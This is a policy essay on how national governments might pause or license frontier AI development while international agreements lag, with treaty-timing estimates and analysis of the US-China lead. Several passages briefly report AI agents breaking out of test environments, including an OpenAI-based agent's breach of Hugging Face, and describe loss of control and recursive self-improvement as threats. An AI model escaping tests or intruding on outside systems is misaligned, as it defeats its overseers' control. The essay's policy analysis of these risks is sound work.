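# Pause or License: What National Governments Can Do About Frontier AI When International Governance Comes Too Late

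## What a government decides when no international agreement is ready

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have argued over whether developers should need official permission to build or release such models, and whether governments should pause the work. An international agreement would be the obvious way to settle this, since a model built in one country can do harm in another, but as of December 2026 no binding agreement limits frontier development. A government that takes the dangers seriously has to decide what its own law should do in the meantime.

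### Frontier models and who builds them

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, unlike a narrow system that only predicts, say, how toxic a molecule is. The word "could" is important because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a rule that applied only after danger was proven would often start too late.

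Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have since used measurable thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, sets its thresholds in dollars, requiring more than $100 million of computing power and at least $500 million in annual revenue from the system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company can easily meet one bill's thresholds and not the other's.

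Most of these developers are American. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a closer race, in which American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025 and the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The two sources disagree about whether China has ever led, but both indicate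 that it is not years behind.

Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. By Epoch AI's measure, the best of these open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. In hacking ability the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If these lags hold, many people will be able to do what only a few companies can do today in well under a year.

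The proposals address four main dangers. The first two are misuse of a model to build biological weapons and to carry out cyberattacks. According to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Scott Wisor of the nonprofit Secure AI testified in Illinois that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. The third is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it; several companies' models broke into outside systems during 2026. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, which covers all of these dangers and lists agents escaping from secure test environments as a separate risk. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems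 do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors, so progress could become too fast for anyone to check. A bill from the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have federal evaluators track this and ask developers how much of the work goes ahead without human review.

### The stages at which rules can apply

A government can intervene at each stage of a frontier model's development and use. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) counted three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need a second license to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. It now makes sense to split deployment into internal use and public release, because companies use models internally well before the public sees them, and sometimes never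 release them.

Hardware is the easiest stage to see. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the United States hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Licensing also already exists at this stage. American chipmakers need government approval to sell advanced chips to China, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The weakness of regulating hardware is that chips have many uses. A rule on chips limits how much computing power a developer can gather, but not what the developer does with it.

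A new model starts as random numbers and acquires its abilities during training, by processing enormous amounts of data. Smith's main argument for regulating training is that if a developer trains a powerful model in a poorly secured cluster, a rival state can steal it before any release rule applies.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or instead of public release. Laws can easily miss this stage. The AI Kill Switch Act was prompted by a July breach in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points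 out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so on that reading the bill would not have covered it.

Most proposals focus on release because that is when the public first gets access to the model. For an open-weight model, release is also the last chance to intervene, because regulators cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

### Instruments, from weak to strong

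Governments have a range of tools for these stages. Roughly in order of strength:

- Registration: a developer tells the government that it exists and what it is building. Anderljung and colleagues proposed this, together with reporting duties, so that regulators could see what was under way.
- Disclosure: a developer publishes how it manages severe risks and reports serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws of this type, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.
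- Audit: an outsider checks whether the developer does what it has published. Illinois lawmakers added this duty to a bill that otherwise followed the other two states.
- License: a developer must hold official permission before a named step, such as training, internal use or release. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed federal charter for AI companies is an example.
- Emergency halt order: an official stops one model or one company because of a specific danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security this power.
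- Pause: the law halts named development activities across the whole field, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked in 2023 for a halt of at least six months, and for governments to impose one if the labs did not.
- Permanent ban: the law forbids an activity with no date or condition for lifting the prohibition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose this for superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human level.

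The ranking is only rough. A halt order can cost one company a great deal of money without restricting its competitors, while a license puts a smaller burden on every developer it covers.

A developer needs a license to proceed legally. A certificate, which is often confused with a license, is evidence that a developer has met some standard, and a developer may proceed without one. Anderljung and colleagues treated voluntary certification as a form of self-regulation that might help but would probably not be enough, and offered licensing as one of the stronger alternatives. An audit is different again, since an auditor can report a failure without having the power to stop the developer. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, mixes these terms in a way that is easy to misread. It includes a license, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) shows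 that the license would go to auditors, and developers would need no permission. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would issue the license.

Several bills come close to requiring a license. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (text at congress.wiki) would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without first meeting the bill's duties, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Its stated condition is compliance, which is not quite the same as an official's approval. The American AI Security Act of November 2026 comes nearer to a license. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model before release, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. But the developer could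 go ahead anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump's executive order of June 2, by contrast, provides for voluntary government access to models before wider sharing and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

A government can also license the company instead of the model. Under Jayapal's plan, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every charter would need renewal after ten years, and high-risk systems would still need separate approval before release.

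Unlike a license, an emergency halt order leaves development lawful until an official intervenes, so the government has to notice the danger. Orders under the Kill Switch Act could range from throttling a model's capabilities to limiting access to shutting it down completely, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying them. Lieu pointed to a similar step under existing law, the Commerce Department's use of export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

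The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent ban and a pause that lasts until a licensing system exists. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes a ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. For other advanced AI, the bill imposes a halt until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a review process in place. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One difficulty with the ban is that officials would have to say at what point a broad set of abilities adds up to superintelligence, as TechRadar noted in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and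 'national emergency'*.

A badly chosen end condition can turn a pause into a ban. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. The moratorium would be permanent if Congress never passed such legislation.

A company's own delay is neither a pause nor a ban in this sense, because no law requires it. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, saying it was too powerful. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised in some form to stop or delay if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, complains that none has taken meaningful steps to honor the promise. That judgment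 is partisan, and the Mythos decision is some evidence against it. Still, a company can withdraw its promise at any time, and the promise does not bind its competitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would favor a pause or slowdown if others joined, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A bill from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) would allow, but not require, companies to coordinate such delays, with written notice beforehand.

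### What it means for an agreement to come in time

An agreement is late if the danger it is meant to prevent can arise before the agreement binds anyone. A government does not have to be sure that a dangerous model is coming next year, only to think it a real possibility. Summit declarations do not bind anyone, and neither do treaties that states have signed but not yet brought into force.

Whether an agreement comes too late also depends on the danger. If the companies' own evaluations are right that models can already help people make biological weapons, an agreement to stop models from acquiring that ability is too late and could at most limit who can use them. An agreement on recursive self-improvement might still come in time, depending on how far the labs have got.

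The same test applies to national law. Suppose, for illustration, that the danger could arise 24 months from now at the earliest, and that a treaty would take 60 months to bind anyone, a working license office 30, and a short law imposing a pause six. The treaty would be three years late and the licenses six months late, but a pause that began in month six could hold until the license office opened in month 30. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a campaign to halt all frontier development, makes this kind of argument when he says that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. If the danger could instead arise no earlier than month 36, the licenses would be ready six months ahead of it, and the case for a pause would be much weaker.

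A government has four options. The first is to wait, relying on disclosure, audits and voluntary accords while diplomats negotiate. Trump leans this way; he has encouraged the industry to police itself, and his administration argues that heavy restrictions would hurt American competitiveness. The second is to let development continue but require licenses, which takes a regulator who understands the technology. Smith favors licensing but warned that the federal government lacked the expertise and that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful companies. The third is to pause development for a fixed period or until some condition other than licensing is met. The fourth is to pause until licenses exist, as Sanders and Casar propose.

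Every option raises three questions. The first is whether states would actually adopt it, given what they stand to lose to rivals that do not. The second is what the law would say about which developers it covers, at which stage it applies, who checks compliance, and what ends it. The third is whether to pass domestic rules first and build an agreement on them, or to reach the agreement first. The answers depend heavily on the two dates in the calculation above, when the danger could arise and when an agreement could bind.

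## Estimating whether an international agreement will come in time

An official has to estimate two dates, and it is easier to start with the date when an agreement could bind the countries where companies build frontier models, because diplomats publish their calendars.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The broadest talks are at the United Nations. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel gathers evidence but cannot make rules. In September, it published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, which found that stopping that incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

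The Dialogue drew representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*) and meets again in New York in May 2027 (王 and 陈, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua). It is a forum for discussion, and its conclusions are not binding. In the consultation beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI expertise and equipment) first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, 2026, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

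On September 21, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a more specific appeal. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the appeal names no thresholds and sets no deadline, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight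 of frontier AI models* (2026). Even if the signatories adopted the whole appeal as a treaty among themselves, it would not cover most frontier developers, since nearly all of them are based elsewhere.

The rest of that week showed how far apart the big powers were. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Trump also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The G7 leaders, who met in Evian, France, in 2026, have not agreed on any binding limit either. In September, Støre was still asking the G7 to get more involved, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *22 χώρες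 ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

Days after rejecting a global scheme, Trump agreed to a bilateral one during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The United States and China set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what notice each side would give the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

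The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side has explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or give a date (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Nothing the two governments have announced limits what a company may train or release.

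Britain's plan has the firmest date. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, will propose standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

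A G20 compact, however, would be a political promise. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025), a generally favorable review of nine years of G20 texts, notes that the group's 2019 AI principles were explicitly non-binding. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already asked the G20 for a global AI compact in November 2025 (The Telegraph India, *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*), and the United States has since asked the group not to govern AI at all. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Even if the Manchester summit succeeded completely, governments would still have to negotiate a treaty or write the promises into their own laws.

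The pattern goes back to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. Twenty-eight nations, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there about AI risks, but binding regulation was not among the goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is the only binding AI treaty to do so since then. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on frontier development. Three years after Bletchley, the declarations are more specific, but governments still have not begun to negotiate such a limit.

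### How long earlier treaties took

Three arms-control and environmental treaties give a rough idea of how long the rest could take.

| Treaty | First serious proposal | Opened for signature | In force | Years, proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Ireland's draft resolution at the UN | July 1968 | March 1970 | about 11 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972, draft from the Soviet Union and its allies | January 1993 | April 1997 | about 25 |
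| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1983, Nordic proposal to control CFCs | September 1987 | January 1989 | about 6 |

Choosing the "first serious proposal" involves judgment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took less than five years to come into force if counted from the first American draft in 1965, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 if counted from the 1980 working group in Geneva. The table also includes only treaties that came into force, so it omits the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states signed in 1996 and which has never done so. Even a treaty in force does not bind countries that stay out. France and China, both nuclear powers, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

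A treaty as quick as the Montreal Protocol would arrive in 2032 if we count from the September 2026 appeal, or in 2029 if we count from the Bletchley summit. The worked example below uses an average of five years from now, which is therefore fairly hopeful.

There is a decent case for hope. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the UN panel reported in July that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. An AI agreement could therefore cover most of the frontier with only two ratifications, while the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 to take effect. Talks can also move fast once the main rivals agree. After years of deadlock over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty,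 Washington and Moscow submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty was in force about two and a half years later.

Verification is the main reason to expect an AI agreement to take longer. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the security researcher Muhammad Amir writes that inspectors can look at a centrifuge cascade but cannot examine a model in the same way. He also argues that AI's ingredients are too widely spread for nuclear-style enforcement. The second claim is probably too strong for frontier AI, where training takes huge data centers and chips that mostly come from one manufacturer. Inspectors could count those, but they would have much more trouble finding out what the chips were computing or how a company was using an unreleased model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld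 its latest model even from Britain's AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Foreign inspectors would presumably find access even harder to get.

Rivalry between the US and China makes agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead. Amir argues that a pause would require each side to give up an advantage today without being able to confirm that the other had done the same. He thinks other limits, such as human control over lethal force and crisis channels between major powers, don't require that trust because each side gains from them whatever its rival does. Trump and Xi have announced measures close to these. If Amir is right, the two governments have started with the easy parts,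 and their quick progress on them is little evidence of how soon they could agree on limits to development.

### When the danger could arise

Published estimates of when the danger will arrive vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. One of the most recent comes from AISI's directors, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, but that they were "highly uncertain" about this. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, they thought AI's role in building its successors could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

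The letter's evidence includes Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of its research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. It also includes OpenAI's figure that its average researcher directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These numbers are largely the developers' own estimates, and doing most of the work on a task is well short of running a research program. The directors also said progress might slow because computing power and new training data are scarce and models are poor at interpreting ambiguous results. AISI's *Technical primer* also makes no firm prediction about how far or how fast the automation will go.

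According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling every five months or less, and the newest models were improving faster still. Over the 12 months to the Manchester summit, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 if it doubled every eight months, or 5.3 if it doubled every five. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told the country to be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

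Estimates of how soon AI could cause severe harm vary widely. Three leading companies say they have already built models that could give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk that AI ends the human species within ten years at more than 10%. The UN panel declined to make any prediction about severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

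None of these sources gives a full probability distribution, so the official has to pick one, and it makes sense to do this separately for each danger.

### A worked example

In the previous section's illustration, the treaty arrived after exactly 60 months and the danger after exactly 24. Suppose instead that these are averages, five years and two years, and that the two arrival times are independent and exponentially distributed. The chance of arrival per unit of time is then constant, at 1/5 = 0.2 a year for the treaty and 1/2 = 0.5 a year for the danger.

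The treaty comes first if it arrives at some time t and the danger has not arrived by then. The density for the treaty arriving at t is 0.2e^(−0.2t), and the probability that the danger is still to come is e^(−0.5t). Multiplying the two and integrating over all t gives

P(treaty first) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

So the treaty comes first about 29% of the time. The same formula gives the following results for other averages, all of them illustrative.

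| Average wait for treaty | Danger in 1 year | Danger in 2 years | Danger in 5 years | Danger in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 5 years | 17% | 29% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 years | 9% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

The chance that a treaty arrives before the danger depends only on the ratio of their average waiting times. If the treaty takes five years on average, the danger would have to be 45 years away on average for the treaty to have a 90% chance of coming first. The model also assumes that the treaty's chance of arriving stays the same however long it has already taken. If the danger comes first, the treaty is therefore still five years away on average, and national law might have to fill that gap.

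The odds that a treaty comes in time depend heavily on the danger in question. If Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% in ten years, the matching average wait is about 95 years, and the five-year treaty comes first 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, humanity goes extinct, so an official has to weigh the severity of that outcome as well as its probability.

The model makes several simplifications, and most of them overstate the treaty's chances. It allows a treaty to take effect tomorrow, which is impossible. Suppose no treaty can bind anyone for two years and the average wait after that is three more, so that the overall average is still five. The chance that the treaty arrives before the danger then drops from 29% to about 15%, because the danger has a 63% chance of arriving in the first two years. The model also assumes that the treaty works. If there is only an even chance that the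 right countries join and comply, the estimate halves again.

The biggest omission is the link between the two dates. A serious scare could hasten a treaty by frightening governments into action. It could also hasten the danger, if governments respond by racing to build better AI for defense, or reveal that the danger was already closer than expected. If a scare halves the average wait for both, the chance that the treaty comes in time stays at 29%. If it cuts the treaty's average wait from five years to one and the danger's from two to one, the chance rises to 50%.

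The Hugging Face breach offers some evidence of how strong this effect is. Within about two months of the breach, the UN panel had written its brief, 22 leaders had signed an appeal that mentioned AI systems getting around testing safeguards, and Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel. That is quick by diplomatic standards, but no government took on a binding duty. A worse incident might do more, but governments that waited for one would be acting too late to prevent it.

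### Signs that the talks are too slow

An official can also compare when the danger could arise with how long a treaty takes to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol entered into force about 15 months after it was signed. If the G20 signed a binding treaty in Manchester, which is more than Burnham has proposed, and it took as long, it would enter into force in early 2029. An official who thinks the danger could arise before then does not need to wait for further signs that an agreement will come too late.

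For someone with a later date in mind, several events over the next year will help show whether an agreement will come in time. If no group of states has begun to draft binding limits on frontier development by the end of the UN Dialogue in May 2027, a treaty containing such limits is hard to imagine before 2030. It would also be a bad sign if the American and Chinese officials kept meeting without defining an incident or naming any limit on development. Drafts of the Manchester Compact should start to circulate during 2027, and it will be easy to see whether they contain duties and whether the United States intends to sign. Verification has to be practiced as well as written into an agreement, so an official should ask whether any government has let foreign inspectors into a large AI data center, even as a trial.

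Indicators of how soon the danger will arrive matter as much as indicators of diplomatic progress. If the share of research tasks that AI mostly handles keeps climbing from 26%, or the doubling time for cyber tasks keeps shrinking, the official should expect the danger sooner, even if negotiations are on schedule.

The usual reply is that a government can delay a treaty by declaring that it will come too late. Its diplomats lose influence, other states conclude that it has given up on restraint, and companies press for national rules that are then hard to merge. This harm is real, and the model gives a rough estimate of its size. If the declaration raised the average wait for a treaty from five years to eight, the treaty's chance of coming first would fall from 29% to 20%.

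In return, the government gets whatever protection its own law provides. Suppose national measures have a probability q of holding off the danger until a late treaty arrives. The total chance of being covered is 0.20 + 0.80q, which exceeds 0.29 once q is above about 11%. If acting alone did much more damage to diplomacy and the average wait rose to 20 years, q would have to exceed 21%. These thresholds are low, but they account only for the harm to the talks, not for any other drawbacks of acting alone.

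A government can also avoid much of the problem by not making the declaration. Baerbock thought agreement among 193 states almost impossible, but said that countries need not wait for it and that groups acting together could shape the global framework before it existed. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN and in the same statement urged every country to license AI companies immediately. An official who finds the odds of a timely agreement too low can keep sending diplomats to the talks and start drafting domestic law, just as the United States acted on ozone before there was a treaty.

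## Weighing the risks of acting alone

National law might slow the talks, but the objection officials will hear most often is that if the United States holds back its own developers, China will overtake them and the world will be no safer. Some people who want AI to slow down oppose a unilateral pause for this reason.

### The race argument

The argument supposes that the United States halts frontier training by law while developers elsewhere, above all in China, carry on. The American lead would then shrink with every month of the halt. If the halt lasted long enough, a less careful developer would be the first to build a dangerous system. Even if it ended before then, the United States would have lost lead time that it may need later. With a rival close behind, it would find it much harder to stop again if it discovered a serious problem in a more powerful model.

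The last premise matters most because it holds even if no country overtakes another. A country that is eight months ahead can pause for some months and choose when to do so. If it pauses now, it may use up those months on models that are less dangerous than later ones. Someone who believes this can still favor a treaty and want governments to have the power to stop AI companies, but would object to a government using that power early and alone.

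Anthropic's chief executive, whose company a pause would stop, accepts much of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first ground concerns acting alone, since the other two would count equally against a pause that every country joined. In his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei never explains why he thinks safe development is possible, and asked whether he would want a pause if all the relevant parties took part.

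In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI development to slow down. He argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful systems go wrong. Today's models can, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he also thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so the length of that lead matters a great deal.

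### How far ahead American developers are

The most careful public measurement is from CAISI (2026), which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks chosen beforehand. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best American models, close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found for the period since 2023. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI included tests that nobody outside could have trained for, and DeepSeek did worst on some of those.

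Other estimates are lower. Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica put Chinese models two to three months behind, while an unnamed Anthropic executive had said six to 12 months that same week. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% of benchmark score in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

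A gap in scores is a poor measure of a gap in time, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished test of translating programs between languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The 3% figure comes from a single public leaderboard, so it deserves less weight than the estimates in months.

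The lead may have grown since. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 on one broad index and the best Chinese model 47. It also reported a projection that the gap could widen to nine months. In hacking, the US government estimates that one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is about four months behind, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, calculated for Epoch AI that it is six or seven months behind. All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that either side is holding back.

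### How much of the lead a pause uses up

Let L be the lead in months, P the length of the pause in months, and r the rival's speed during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. At r = 1 the rival carries on as before, and at r = 0.5 it makes three months' progress in six. If the leader stands still, its remaining lead is

L − rP.

If the United States had an eight-month lead and paused for six months, it would still be two months ahead at r = 1 and five months ahead at r = 0.5. The table gives more cases for an eight-month lead. A negative number means the rival has moved ahead. All values of r are illustrative.

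| Rival's speed (r) | Lead left after 6 months | Lead left after 12 months | Longest pause before the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.5 months | 5 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 5 months | 2 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 3.5 months | −1 month | about 11 months |
| 1 | 2 months | −4 months | 8 months |
| 1.25 | 0.5 months | −7 months | about 6 months |

The rival catches up when r equals L/P, the lead divided by the length of the pause. For an eight-month lead and a six-month pause, that is 1.33, so China would have to speed up by a third to draw level. If the lead is really four months, China draws level during the same pause at r = 0.67, and if DeepSeek's figure of two months is right, at r = 0.33. A one-year halt, the low end of what Amodei thinks would be so valuable, uses up an eight-month lead unless r is below 0.67. A two-year halt uses it up unless r is below 0.33.

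A slowdown reduces the lead by less than a halt does. If the leader continues at a fraction s of its normal speed, its remaining lead is L − (r − s)P. For example, if the leader works at half speed for six months while its rival works at full speed, an eight-month lead shrinks to five months.

### What evidence there is about the rival's speed

Existing chip controls are no reason to expect a low r, because the rival's normal speed already reflects them. Only changes during a pause would affect r.

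The supply of new American models to copy would change. Labs can copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in December 2025 that Chinese labs large and small were doing this. Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation.

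*America First* concludes that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models alone might slow the whole world, with no treaty needed. The essay admits that this is speculation and that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets". It also notes that Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use, which they could hardly have done by copying. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models, and the essay sensibly asks for someone to try.

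There is some indirect evidence that a follower would struggle to push the frontier forward without a leader. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation may explain its failure on the hardest tasks. Distillation may carry over ordinary skills better than the most difficult ones, but a shortage of chips could produce the same pattern.

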